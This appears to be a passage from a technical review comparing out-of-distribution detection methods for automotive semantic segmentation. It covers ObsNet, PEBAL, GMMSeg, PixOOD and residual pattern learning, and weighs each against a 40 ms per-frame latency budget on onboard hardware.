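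Suppose the approved network takes 20 ms and each frame has a limit of 40 ms. The filters of standardized max logits would add about 5 ms. ObsNet would add about 28 ms and exceed the limit, unless the carmaker spread ObsNet's work over the spare time of two frames and checked every second image. Residual pattern learning is probably the best method to try first if the features are accessible, because it allows outlier training without changing the approved labels. The carmaker would still have to time its side block on the car's hardware.

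Yan and Elger argue that training on synthetic outliers makes a method less practical for real-time or plug-and-play systems. The objection is fair for the approved network, but outlier training doesn't slow detection on the road, because it ends before the car drives. Their own training-free method needs Mask2Former's queries, so it wouldn't fit this network either, and it also runs CLIP.

### A new network on limited hardware

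A carmaker training a new network for a small onboard computer can easily retrain it, but every extra network has to run within the same 40 ms. Entropy maximization, PEBAL and NFlowJS suit this case because they do their extra computation during training and need one forward pass in the car. GMMSeg also needs only one pass, plus some time to compute the Gaussian densities.

The main risk is lower mIoU, and the drop may be larger for a weaker network, as it was for DualGCN. The carmaker should therefore train the same small network with and without outliers, and compare both versions with a post-hoc score.

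Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes and ensembles of full-size networks are unrealistic here. ObsNet would leave only about 17 of the 40 ms for the segmentation network. Resynthesis would need a much faster generator and comparison network, since those stages alone took 128 ms in SynBoost's light version on a 1080 Ti. Mask2Former is still possible with a smaller backbone, but RbA was much weaker with ResNet101.

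Real-time PixOOD could run beside a small segmentation network. If the two ran one after the other on the Orin, the segmentation network would have about 27 ms per frame at 640 pixels and 12 ms at 896. PixOOD also produces class scores, so one backbone could in principle do both tasks. But at 640 pixels, its grid of 45 by 22 patches is too coarse to outline a distant pedestrian. The carmaker would also need to restrict PixOOD to the road, where its scores are reliable, and test it on small obstacles at the resolution the car will use.
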